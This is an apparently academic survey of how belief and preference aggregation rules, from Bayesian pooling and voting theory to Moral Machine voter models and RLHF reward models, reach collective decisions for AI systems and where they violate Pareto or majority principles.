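A planner who held the earlier average and updated it by Bayes' rule would give the first man a 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 chance of being stronger. If the men update first and she then averages their beliefs, she gets 0.72. In Dietrich's example, the second man doesn't mind dying, and the duel has an expected group utility of about 0.08 with the first method and −0.19 with the second. No duel has a utility of 0, so the duel is the better option only with the first method. A system that averages beliefs can therefore reach different decisions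 depending on whether a report arrives before or after it combines them, and someone could influence the decision by holding the report back.

Multiplying avoids this because the rule works with the ratios between the states' probabilities, and ruling out one state doesn't change the ratios between the others. Either order gives about 0.80. Dietrich proves that, except when there are exactly two states, only rules of this type update correctly, vary continuously and satisfy a minimal Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone has the same beliefs. His result has to be multi-profile because new information changes the profile. It doesn't require equal weights.

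The drawback is that anyone with a positive weight can rule out a state for the whole group. If one respondent is certain that a vehicle's backup brakes cannot fail, the system must treat failure as impossible, however likely the others think it is.

### Keeping the Pareto principle

In 2019, Yves Sprumont proposed a rule that keeps the Pareto principle in full. As Brandl explains, it also rescales utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, but it calculates each person's expected utility from that person's own belief. Each man expects 0.9 from the duel, for a total of 1.8. The total without a duel is 1.67, so this rule ranks the duel higher.

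| Beliefs | Utilities | Result | Duel, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Weighted sum | Single-profile | Rejected |
| Plain average | Sum, each scaled 0 to 1 | Multi-profile | Rejected |
| Product, rescaled | Weighted sum | Multi-profile | Rejected |
| Each person's own | Sum, each scaled 0 to 1 | Multi-profile | Approved |

Sprumont's planner does not maximise expected utility for any single belief. She prefers the duel, although she values each of its two possible outcomes at 1 and no duel at 1.67. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that neither rational agents nor AI systems have to maximise expected utility, so a designer might accept some departures from it. But this planner chooses an option she knows will turn out worse by her own ranking, which is harder to defend than Diamond's preference for a coin toss.

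The result arises because the sum gives each person's utilities more weight in the states he thought more likely. In the state where the first man wins, his utilities have a weight of 0.9 and the second man's have a weight of 0.1, because those are the probabilities they gave to that state.

### Weights that follow predictions

Critch and Russell find the same pattern in a machine that serves several principals over time. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake gives each a utility of 20, but if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted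 sum of their expected utilities can give both of them an expected utility of 27.

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, judged by the principals' own beliefs, exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities for some pair of starting weights. The policy estimates each principal's utility using that principal's own model of the world, and multiplies each starting weight by the probability that the principal's model gave to what the machine has observed. With equal starting weights, observing a red cake gives Alice a weight of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while splitting it scores 20.

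These shifts in weight accumulate. If Alice gave a 60% chance to each of ten independent events that the machine then observed, and Bob gave each a 40% chance, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. The calculation resembles Bayesian updating. The machine acts as if a hidden coin toss had decided whose model of the world is true and whose interests count, and it were inferring the result from its observations.

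The argument for shifting weights is that both principals want them. Critch and Russell hope that more attractive terms will persuade companies or nations to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. They assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so neither exploits the other's ignorance of the disagreement.

But the agreement over the cake has the same flaw as the one over the duel. The bet gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 30, whatever the colour, while splitting the cake gives them 40. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test for such cases. Unlike tastes, beliefs can be wrong, and when people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one person may be mistaken. A unanimous preference therefore counts only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. Alice prefers the bet to half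 the cake only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. No shared belief meets both conditions, so the bet fails the test.

Two companies that understand the terms can reasonably agree to such a bet, but it is much harder to justify for people who never chose to bet. Suppose software that allocates kidneys used these weights, and a patient had predicted that a new drug would fail. If the drug worked, she would lose priority, although she needed the kidney as much as before. Patients with the worst information would tend to lose most. A designer could set a minimum weight for everyone, but wherever the minimum changed a decision, the policy would generally no longer be Pareto-optimal by the principals' own beliefs.

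Even when both sides enter the agreement willingly, the side that loses the bets has a reason to break it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts depend on the principals being willing to honour them after the bets are settled. They suggest further work on helping principals share information first, which would remove some of the disagreements the machine would otherwise treat as bets.

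### Judgments that stay incomplete

People often cannot give an exact probability. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a person has a set of plausible beliefs and ranks x at least as high as y only if all of them support that ranking. Otherwise she may reserve judgment. If each duellist thinks his chance of winning could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, neither is sure enough to favour the duel, so the Pareto principle no longer requires it.

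*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) builds on a 2016 result by Eric Danan and colleagues. If the planner, like the stakeholders, may reserve judgment, she can satisfy the Pareto principle and give everyone a positive weight, as long as at least one belief is plausible to all the stakeholders. Every belief in her own set must then be one they all find plausible.

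Kurata and Nakamura add a principle for people who reserve judgment: if no stakeholder thinks x is at least as good as y, the planner must not think so either. This brings the conflict back. Suppose a reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in another, and gives Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives both of them 0. Both think each state has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann would expect 10 from the reform if her good state had probability 0.8, and so would Bob if his did, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good. The planner therefore must not say so either. But the reform's total is −40 in both states, so adding up utilities favours the status quo under any belief.

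This unanimity is spurious even though the people have identical sets of beliefs, because each relies on a different belief from the set. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when tastes vary enough, the planner can give several people positive weight only if those people share one exact belief.

They therefore limit the principle to options over which people's tastes agree. Suppose the reform now gives both Ann and Bob 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann puts this probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither thinks that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Under Danan and colleagues' weaker Pareto principle, the planner could still settle on 0.8 alone and approve the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's principle rules this out. Whichever plausible belief we pick from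 each stakeholder, the planner's set of beliefs must contain some weighted average of those picks. If we pick 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, the set must include a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, at which the reform is not worthwhile.

In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), Kurata and Nakamura consider people who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. The unrestricted principle causes no such impossibility in this case. The planner has a set of utility functions, which must include some weighted sum for each combination of the stakeholders' plausible utility functions.

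The vehicle has to act even when the planner reserves judgment. In the 2025 paper, Kurata and Nakamura discuss keeping the incomplete ranking as a record of what the group can support and using a separate rule to choose. A cautious rule picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility over the planner's set of beliefs. The resulting complete ranking doesn't itself satisfy their principle, because it decides cases on which every stakeholder reserved judgment. Software with more time, such as a kidney programme's, could instead pass these cases to a doctor.

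## Voting on learned rankings

All the rules so far take a complete preference profile as input, but the designer of an autonomous vehicle may have only a few answers from each of many people. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fit a statistical model to each person's answers and use the models' predictions as votes. They also argue that the choice of voting rule matters little, because nearly all the usual ones choose the same option. This is surprising, since plurality, the Borda count and pairwise majority picked three different winners in the example with 21 voters.

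### From survey answers to a decision

The design has four steps:

1. **Data collection.** People compare pairs of options and say which they prefer.
2. **Learning.** Software fits a model to each person's answers, which predicts how she would rank any set of options.
3. **Summarisation.** The software combines the individual models into one summary model, which stands for everyone.
4. **Aggregation.** When the vehicle meets a dilemma, it uses the summary model to predict how the population would rank the options on the menu, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

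The first three steps happen in advance, because a vehicle about to crash couldn't query a million models in time. The fourth is a last resort, for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

The data came from Moral Machine, a website built to study how people judge such accidents. Each session presents 13 dilemmas, and the respondent chooses which of two groups the vehicle should sacrifice in each. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They described each option with 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are in total, and how many belong to each of 20 character types, such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs.

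### Rankings as random draws

People don't always answer similar questions the same way, so the model in step 2 is a permutation process, which gives each possible ranking a probability. The process is consistent if removing an option doesn't change how likely each ranking of the remaining options is. For example, if a person ranks a above b with probability 0.7 when c is available, she must do so with the same probability when c isn't.

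A consistent process works as if the person drew a random utility for each option and then sorted the options by the results. Two standard models differ in how they make the draws:

- In the **Thurstone–Mosteller** model, the utility of x has a normal distribution with mean μₓ and variance ½, independently of the other options. The person prefers a to b with probability Φ(μₐ − μ_b), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If a's mean is higher by 1, she chooses a 84% of the time.
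- In the **Plackett–Luce** model, the draws come from a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly skewed. The probability of preferring a to b is 1/(1 + e^−(μₐ − μ_b)/γ), where γ sets the amount of noise.

Noothigattu and colleagues use the first model and assume that μₓ, the modelled utility of x, is a weighted sum of x's features, μₓ = β·x, where β is the list of the person's weights. For example, if her weights are −2 for each girl killed and −1 for each elderly man killed, an option that kills one of each has a utility of −3, ignoring the other features. Each feature's weight is the same whatever the other features are, so the formula cannot represent someone who thinks that a girl's age should matter less if she is crossing illegally.

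The software estimates β from all the person's answers. If she chose option X over option Z, the model gives that answer the probability Φ(β·(X − Z)), and the software picks the weights that maximize the product of these probabilities. In step 3 it averages the weights of all N people, so the summary model has β̄ = (β₁ + … + β_N)/N. In step 4 it chooses the option with the highest β̄·x, without counting votes.

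### Why the rules agree

A theorem about the summary model justifies skipping the count. We can read the model's probabilities as shares of a population, so that a ranking with probability 0.3 appears on 30% of the ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under either the Thurstone–Mosteller or the Plackett–Luce model, every anonymous, neutral and monotonic voting rule makes the option with the highest modelled utility a winner, possibly tied with others. A rule is monotonic if moving a winner up in people's rankings never makes it lose and never turns a losing rival into a winner.

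The proof compares a, the option with the highest modelled utility, with any other option b. Take two possible values for their draws, u₁ > u₂. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the draws are e^(2(u₁ − u₂)(μₐ − μ_b)) times as likely to be u₁ for a and u₂ for b as the reverse. The exponent is never negative, so this factor is at least 1. The other options' draws are independent of these two. Every ranking with a above b is therefore at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. When this is true, a *swap-dominates* b.

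Suppose that a rule selects b but not a. For each ranking with a above b, take the ballots by which it outnumbers the ranking with a and b exchanged. On these ballots, move b up to just below a, then move a down to b's old place. These moves only raise the winner b and lower the loser a, so by monotonicity a still loses. But the new profile is the old one with a and b exchanged throughout. Since b won before, neutrality requires a to win now, a contradiction. Any rule that selects b must therefore also select a, and since a rule has to select something, it selects a.

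Plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which picks the option that beats the most others in pairwise votes, all meet the three conditions. This doesn't conflict with Arrow's theorem, because one model of this kind produces only a narrow range of profiles. For instance, a majority prefers a to b exactly when μₐ > μ_b, so majorities never form a cycle.

### Stability when the menu shrinks

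Noothigattu and colleagues also want the system to be stable. If some of the winners on a large menu are still available on a smaller one, exactly those should win on the smaller menu. This is close to the menu independence that Peitler and Schlag discuss, but it concerns only winners.

The Borda count is not stable in general. Suppose half the population ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half ranks them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count selects x, with an average of 3 points against 2.5 for y. If u and v become unavailable, y wins with 1.5 points against 1 for x, although neither u nor v was close to winning. This cannot happen with the Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model, because the Borda count and Copeland's rule then select only the options with the highest modelled utility, and removing other options doesn't change which these are.

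Fioravanti and colleagues illustrate stability with a vehicle that has no pedestrians in front of it. They say the vehicle should make the same choice between going straight and swerving whether it carries three passengers or two. This requirement is sensible but goes beyond the formal definition, because killing three passengers and killing two are different options, and stability only restricts what happens when options disappear.

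### Majorities and positions

Swap dominance is a very strong relation, and real ballots will rarely satisfy it. Fioravanti and colleagues therefore examine two weaker relations:

- Option a *majority-dominates* b if at least as many people rank a above b as rank b above a.
- Option a *position-dominates* b if, for every number j, at least as many people place a among their top j options as place b there.

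A rule respects one of these relations if, whenever option a dominates option b and the rule selects b, it also selects a. A stricter version requires the rule to reject b whenever a dominates b but b doesn't dominate a, and to select both or neither when each dominates the other.

Few rules satisfy majority dominance on every profile. Fioravanti and colleagues show that the rules of Black, Dodgson, Young, Kemeny, Nanson and Fishburn all fail, as does minimax. For example, suppose three people rank five options, from best to worst, as abcde, edacb and bcdea. Two of the three prefer a to b. But a loses to d, and no option beats or ties with all the others, so Black's rule uses the Borda count, which gives points for position. Option b gets the most points, with 7 to a's 6, so the rule selects b alone. The Schwartz rule satisfies majority dominance because it selects the smallest set of options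 that nothing outside the set beats or ties with. No rule can satisfy the stricter version on every profile, because a majority cycle can require it to reject every option.

Position dominance is easier to respect. It is transitive, though it leaves some pairs of options unranked. Every rule that awards points for places in a ranking respects it, including plurality and the Borda count. A rule also respects the stricter version if it gives each place more points than the one below, as the Borda count does but plurality does not.

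A permutation process is *compatible* with one of the relations if the relation gives a complete and transitive ranking of every menu. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that any rule that respects the relation must then accept the option at the top of this ranking. With majority dominance, a rule satisfies the stricter version exactly when it selects every option that beats or ties with all the others. All seven rules that fail the stricter version without compatibility satisfy it here. With position dominance, rules with strictly decreasing points select exactly the top options.

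Under position dominance, the ranking of two options may depend on the rest of the menu. If one person ranks a, b, c and another ranks b, c, a, then b is ahead of a, because both people place b in their top two and only one places a there. Without c, the two options are level. The guarantee of stability therefore requires the ranking of each pair to stay the same on every menu. Majority dominance meets this requirement when the process is consistent and compatible, because a pairwise vote doesn't depend on the other options.

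Even a process that is compatible with both relations can have two different winners. Fioravanti and colleagues borrow an example with these shares:

| Share of ballots | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4/11 | a, b, c |
| 2/11 | b, a, c |
| 3/11 | b, c, a |
| 2/11 | c, a, b |

Option a beats both b and c by 6 to 5, so it comes first by majority dominance. But b has more first places than a (5 to 4) and more places in the top two (9 to 8), so b comes first by position dominance. The Borda count also selects b, by 14 points to 12.

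This disagreement disappears if each option has an independent random utility from one of several common families, such as the normal, Gumbel, Poisson or gamma distribution. Both relations then rank the options by a single number, which in the Thurstone–Mosteller model is μ. Fioravanti and colleagues see this agreement as justifying the chosen option, and suggest that a designer can cite the properties of all these rules as reasons for the decision. But the rules agree because the model excludes the profiles on which they would differ. If eleven actual people held the rankings in the table, for example, no single model of this kind could reproduce them.

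### Adding utilities under another name

The summary model is even further from a vote than this suggests. The average of the weights, multiplied by the features of x, is the average of everyone's modelled utility for x:

β̄·x = (β₁·x + … + β_N·x)/N.

The vehicle therefore chooses the option with the largest sum of learned utilities. The voting rule in step 4 cannot change this result, so the designer has already chosen a utilitarian rule in step 3.

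Three voters are enough to show the difference. Suppose *a* has a modelled advantage of 1 over *b* for two of them, and *b* has an advantage of 5 over *a* for the third.

| | Modelled advantage of a over b | Chance of a vote for a |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 84% |
| Voter 3 | −5 | Almost 0% |
| Average of the three columns of votes | n/a | 56% |
| Summary model | −1 | 16% |

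If we average the predicted votes, a wins with 56%. If we average the weights first, the summary model predicts that only 16% prefer a, so b wins. Plurality, the Borda count and pairwise majority agree in each case, but the winner depends on whether the designer averages the weights before voting. A designer who does so and tells the public that the vehicle follows the majority would be wrong here, even if every individual model were perfect.

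The same thing happens in the running example if the learned utilities are ten times the numbers given there. The summary model selects B, with a total of 22 against 20 for A. Without the summary, A gets about 61% of the first places and wins under all three voting rules.

Noothigattu and colleagues ideally want the summary model to reproduce the average of everyone's predicted rankings. They know of no direct formula for the best such model, so they use utilities as a proxy. They prove that averaging the weights brings the summary's random utilities as close as possible to the average of the individual ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). This result supports using the summary as an average of utilities, but it doesn't show that the summary preserves the outcome of a vote.

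A utilitarian sum needs a common unit, and here the unit comes from the noise in people's answers. If two respondents have the same priorities but one answers more erratically, perhaps because she is tired, the model gives her smaller weights. She then has less influence on the average, even though she may care just as much. The numbers are also not von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, since the survey contains no gambles.

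The small number of answers makes the scale even less reliable. A typical respondent made about 14 comparisons, and the model has 23 features. If her comparisons are linearly independent, some set of weights predicts all her answers correctly. Doubling those weights makes her answers more probable under the model, so no set fits best. The size of her weights, and therefore her influence, then depends on when the software stops searching or on a penalty the designer adds for large weights.

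### What the tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the system on artificial voters whose true weights they knew. They tested the learning step with 20 voters, checking how often the fitted models led to the same Borda winner as the true ones. They tested the summary step by giving the system the true weights and comparing the summary's choice with the Borda winner on the unsummarised rankings. The last column below gives the summary's accuracy as the number of voters grew.

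| Features and options | Learning, 30 answers each | Learning, 100 answers each | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| 10 features, 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| 20 features, 5 options | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.7% |

With 20 features and 30 answers per voter, the fitted models produced the wrong winner about a quarter of the time. Moral Machine respondents each gave roughly half as many answers, and their models had slightly more features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few answers for accurate individual models, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out when the system combines the models. They could not test the learning step on the real data because nobody knows which options a vote of all 1.3 million people would select.

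They tested the summary step on the real data with 3,000 simulated dilemmas. To estimate the unsummarised vote, they repeatedly drew a respondent at random and then a ranking from that respondent's model. The summary's choice matched the Borda winner of this estimated vote 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

By these figures, the gap between adding utilities and counting votes was usually small, given the fitted models. This is partly because, in the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the chance of a vote for a is close to ½ plus 0.4 times the advantage when the advantage is small, so counting votes is almost the same as adding utilities. If the three voters' advantages were 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5, both methods would choose b. The methods diverge when some people have strong and predictable preferences, and an average over thousands of dilemmas may hide the few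 where this matters most.

The artificial voters were also a favourable case, because their weights all clustered around one centre. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population split into two camps, with identical weights within each camp. Both camps' weight vectors have length 1, so neither gains influence by having larger weights. They calculate how often the averaged weights produce the minority's preferred choice when the camps disagree.

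Under their formula, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes if the two vectors are at right angles, but only about one in eight if the angle is 150 degrees, so that the camps disagree about most things. A utilitarian could reply that a minority is entitled to have its interests counted, not to win a fixed share of disputes. But a designer who expects averaging to blend opposing views in proportion to their support will be disappointed. Using the median of each weight instead of the average is even less proportional, because the majority then wins every dispute.

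### Voting without the summary

Several later projects keep the individual models and count each one as a voter, an approach known as virtual democracy. This is practical when there are fewer voters or more time. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. The stakeholders were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons. Their models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. According to Feffer and colleagues, the project used the Borda count to combine the resulting preferences.

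Without the summary, the choice of voting rule matters again, and one reason to prefer a rule is that it tolerates prediction errors. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) look for rules that are likely to give the same result on predicted preferences as on people's true ones. They prove that the Borda count is robust in this sense, but that none of the many rules that follow pairwise majorities whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking are robust.

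In the example with 21 voters, the Condorcet winner y beats x by only 11 votes to 10. If a model wrongly swaps x and y on one of the 11 ballots that favour y, x becomes the Condorcet winner. Under the Borda count, x leads y by 6 points, and swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot changes the gap by at most 2. A close Borda count can be just as fragile in a particular case, so the theorem is about what is likely across many voters.

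As a compromise, Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing the single summary with a mixture of a few models, perhaps one for each broad moral outlook. This could represent opposing camps more accurately. However, they point out that their theorem would no longer apply, so the designer would again have to choose a rule, and the calculation might be slower. They credit another improvement to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assume that all respondents' weights come from a common distribution. Each person's model can then learn from the others' answers, and it predicts comparisons more accurately.

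### When every majority decision makes everyone worse off

A system that actually counts votes faces an objection in the spirit of Harsanyi. Suppose a city's traffic software decides whether to divert lorries when the main road is blocked. Gail, Hugh and Ivy live on three different side streets. The blockage is equally likely to be in any of three places, and for each place the diversion would take the lorries down a different person's street. The table gives each person's utility from a diversion, where the utility of making the lorries wait is 0.

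| Place of the blockage | Gail | Hugh | Ivy | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Gail | −3 | 1 | 1 | Divert |
| Near Hugh | 1 | −3 | 1 | Divert |
| Near Ivy | 1 | 1 | −3 | Divert |
| Expected utility | −⅓ | −⅓ | −⅓ | |

In each case, two of the three people favour the diversion, so software that follows the majority always diverts. But each person expects to lose ⅓ from this policy, and all three would prefer software that never diverted. Majority voting on each case therefore violates the Pareto principle for lotteries. A rule that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights would reject at least one of the three diversions, because the three weighted totals add up to −1 times the sum of the weights, so at least one must be negative.

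Denying that utilities are comparable between people does not answer this objection, because Gail and the other two each have to compare only their own gains with their own losses.

The designer could instead hold a single vote on the policy, and all three would reject it. But a survey about one accident at a time doesn't include that question. She would need to know how often each case will arise, and she would need models that predict preferences between policies. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine data contain no information about probabilities or degrees of harm.

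It may also matter that survey respondents are usually not the people harmed by the vehicle's decisions. Someone who judges that the vehicle should spare the pedestrians in one case may refuse to trade that judgement off against her judgements in other cases. If so, her preferences don't fit the expected-utility framework, and the objection no longer applies. But a designer who relies on this reply can hardly then add up the respondents' utilities.

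Another reply is that noisy votes already carry some information about strength of preference. Suppose the gains from a diversion were 0.5 and the loss 1.5. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the expected share in favour would be 48%, and the software would let the lorries wait. With the numbers in the table, however, the share is 56%. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a general bound for the Plackett–Luce model. Distortion here is the highest achievable total utility divided by the total for the option that the rule selects. For the Borda count in a large election, it is at most

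s(1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s),

where s measures how sharply votes respond to differences in utility. The bound is about 2.2 when s is 1 and about 10 when s is 10, and the paper gives the same bound for Copeland's rule. The possible loss therefore grows as people vote more predictably, and even a small loss in every case can add up to a policy that everyone would reject.

Rules that keep track of past decisions seem a natural remedy. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies a fixed group of voters who make many decisions by approving options. If 51% of voters always agree, they win every decision under ordinary approval voting. Chandak and colleagues want any 20% of voters who always agree on some option to get their way in at least 20% of decisions. One rule that achieves this is proportional approval voting. A voter who approves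 of k decisions adds 1 + ½ + … + 1/k to the score, and the rule selects the sequence of decisions with the highest total score. Each further success adds less, so the rule favours people who have won less often.

They tested proportional rules on the Moral Machine data, using a model of each of 197 countries as a voter. Each of the 100 rounds had 100 options, generated so that the countries would disagree, and each country approved its predicted favourite. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country. This model made the same choice as ordinary approval voting in 84% of rounds. The proportional rules distributed successes more equally and did better for the countries with the fewest successes. This fits the finding of Feffer and colleagues that a combined model can neglect minorities, although training one model on pooled answers differs somewhat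 from averaging separate models.

But proportional rules don't help Gail, Hugh and Ivy. If the software diverts the lorries in all three cases, each of them approves of two decisions out of three, and the total score is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Letting the lorries wait in one case lowers the score to about 3.8, so proportional approval voting selects diversion every time. Nobody here belongs to a permanent minority, but each person loses more from their one defeat than they gain from their two victories, and approvals don't measure the size of these losses and gains.

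The averaged model avoids the problem if its learned utilities match the table, because every diversion then has a total utility of −1. But it avoids the problem only because it adds up utilities, which again raises the question of whether the noise in people's answers is a fair unit for comparing their utilities.

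## Aggregation inside language-model training

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a model to each respondent and then averaged the models. Chatbot developers usually fit a single model to everyone's choices instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons so that it can score answers, then train the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

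The reward model receives the prompt and the answer, but not the identity of the annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. In their example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives a low score to answers that mention the grant, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

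Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the designers of RLHF had in mind a single user whose comparisons are merely noisy. Pooling many comparisons then averages out the noise. But if annotators disagree because they want different things, the same procedure is an aggregation rule, because it turns a preference profile into a ranking of answers. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing such a rule is a moral decision, and that learning from feedback can hide this decision inside the trained model.

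### Why the reward model follows the Borda count

The usual reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the two-option case of Plackett–Luce. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, an annotator picks a with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another is chosen over it 73% of the time. As with the Moral Machine models, the software finds the scores that make the actual choices most probable, usually with a small penalty on large scores.

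Suppose every pair of answers comes up equally often, and let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins. At the best fit, every answer a satisfies

Σ p(a, b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) + λ·r(a),

where both sums run over all other answers b, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In words, the wins that the scores predict must match the wins in the data, apart from the penalty. If annotators always pick the answer they rank higher, the left side is a's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The right side is larger for answers with higher scores, so an answer with more wins must also have a higher score. The reward model therefore ranks the answers exactly as the Borda count does, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces the equivalence back to work from 2009.

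In the running example, A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and two thirds of those with C. Its win rates add up to 4/3, against 1 for B and 2/3 for C. Without a penalty, the fitted scores are about 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C, so the chatbot learns to give answer A, whereas relative utilitarianism picks B. These scores predict that A beats B 61% of the time and C 72% of the time. The true rate is two thirds in both cases, but the predicted rates still add up to the correct total of 4/3.

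The result changes if the annotators make enough mistakes. Suppose stakeholder i picks x over y with probability σ(β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, B has about 1.11 wins and A has 1.06, so the reward model ranks B first. With β = 10, A is ahead again, by 1.21 to 1.13. This is because noisy choices carry some information about strength of preference, as the lorry example showed, while error-free choices reveal only rankings.

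Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks answers by their average utility if annotators' deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each one. The ranking can be wrong when answers divide people. In one of their examples, 60% of annotators value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For answer b, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values c at 2. Answer a has the highest average, 6, compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and a 60% majority prefers it to each of the others. But the reward model puts b first, because b's vote shares against the other two answers add up to 1.3 (40% against a and 90% against c), while a's add up to 1.2.

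Improving the fitting method can't always solve this. Suppose half the annotators gain 3 units of utility from replacing one answer with another, and the other half lose 1. In a second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3. If everyone picks what they prefer, the comparisons split evenly in both populations, although the replacement raises average utility by 1 in the first and lowers it by 1 in the second. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a similar result for noisy annotators. Even with unlimited pooled data from two annotators who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model, an algorithm can misjudge their average scores by an arbitrarily large amount.

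### Unanimous preferences that the reward model reverses

The Borda count satisfies the Pareto principle, and so does a reward model that can assign any score to each answer. Real reward models have to score answers that were not in their training data, so they calculate scores from features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies scores that are weighted sums of features. A neural network also computes its score this way if developers freeze every layer except the last.

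Suppose the features are length and politeness, measured from some baseline, and the answers in the running example have the values (2, 1) for A, (1, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. The best-fitting weights are about 0.47 for length and 0 for politeness, which reproduce the scores above up to a constant. Suppose we then add a near-copy of each answer. The copies of A and B are slightly shorter, and C′, the copy of C, is slightly shorter but also slightly politer. Stakeholders 1 and 2 like length a little and politeness a lot, so they prefer C′ to C. Stakeholder 3 dislikes length, so she prefers C′ too. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the new comparisons hardly change the weights, and the reward model scores C′ below C even though all three stakeholders prefer C′.

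Ge and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove a general theorem. Training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the scores disagree with the comparisons. The theorem assumes that the loss is either strictly convex, or convex and never falling as disagreement grows, and that a tie between two scores does not minimise it. Under these conditions, the linear reward model violates the Pareto principle for some profiles. The Bradley–Terry loss and the common alternatives meet these conditions.

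The same reward models also violate pairwise majority consistency. If the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking that some set of weights can produce, this axiom requires the reward model to adopt that ranking. A developer can satisfy it by penalising the reward model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. But Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the majority preferences must violate the Pareto principle in some cases.

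Their own rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto, satisfies both axioms. Like Copeland's rule, it scores each answer by how many others it beats. It considers the answers that some set of weights can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the highest score. It then fills second place in the same way, given the first, and so on down the list. Each step requires only a few small linear programs. An answer that most annotators rank first always comes first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. The paper is theoretical and reports no tests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for learning linear rewards that produced fewer violations of the two axioms than a linear Bradley–Terry model, on both artificial and real data. Whether this works for non-linear reward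 models is still open.

A utilitarian would welcome a rule that respects unanimous preferences but has no reason to want pairwise majority consistency. In the running example, the majority ranking is A, B, C. If the weights can produce that ranking, the axiom requires the rule to rank A first, even though B has higher total utility.

### Answers that appear many times

Language models write many of the answers in the training data, and some of these answers are nearly identical. Such near-copies can change which answer the Borda count ranks first. In the example where b beats a by 1.3 wins to 1.2, suppose the data also contain two near-copies of b, and annotators split evenly between b and each copy. Now a has 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 wins and b has 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.3, so a comes first even though no annotator has changed her mind.

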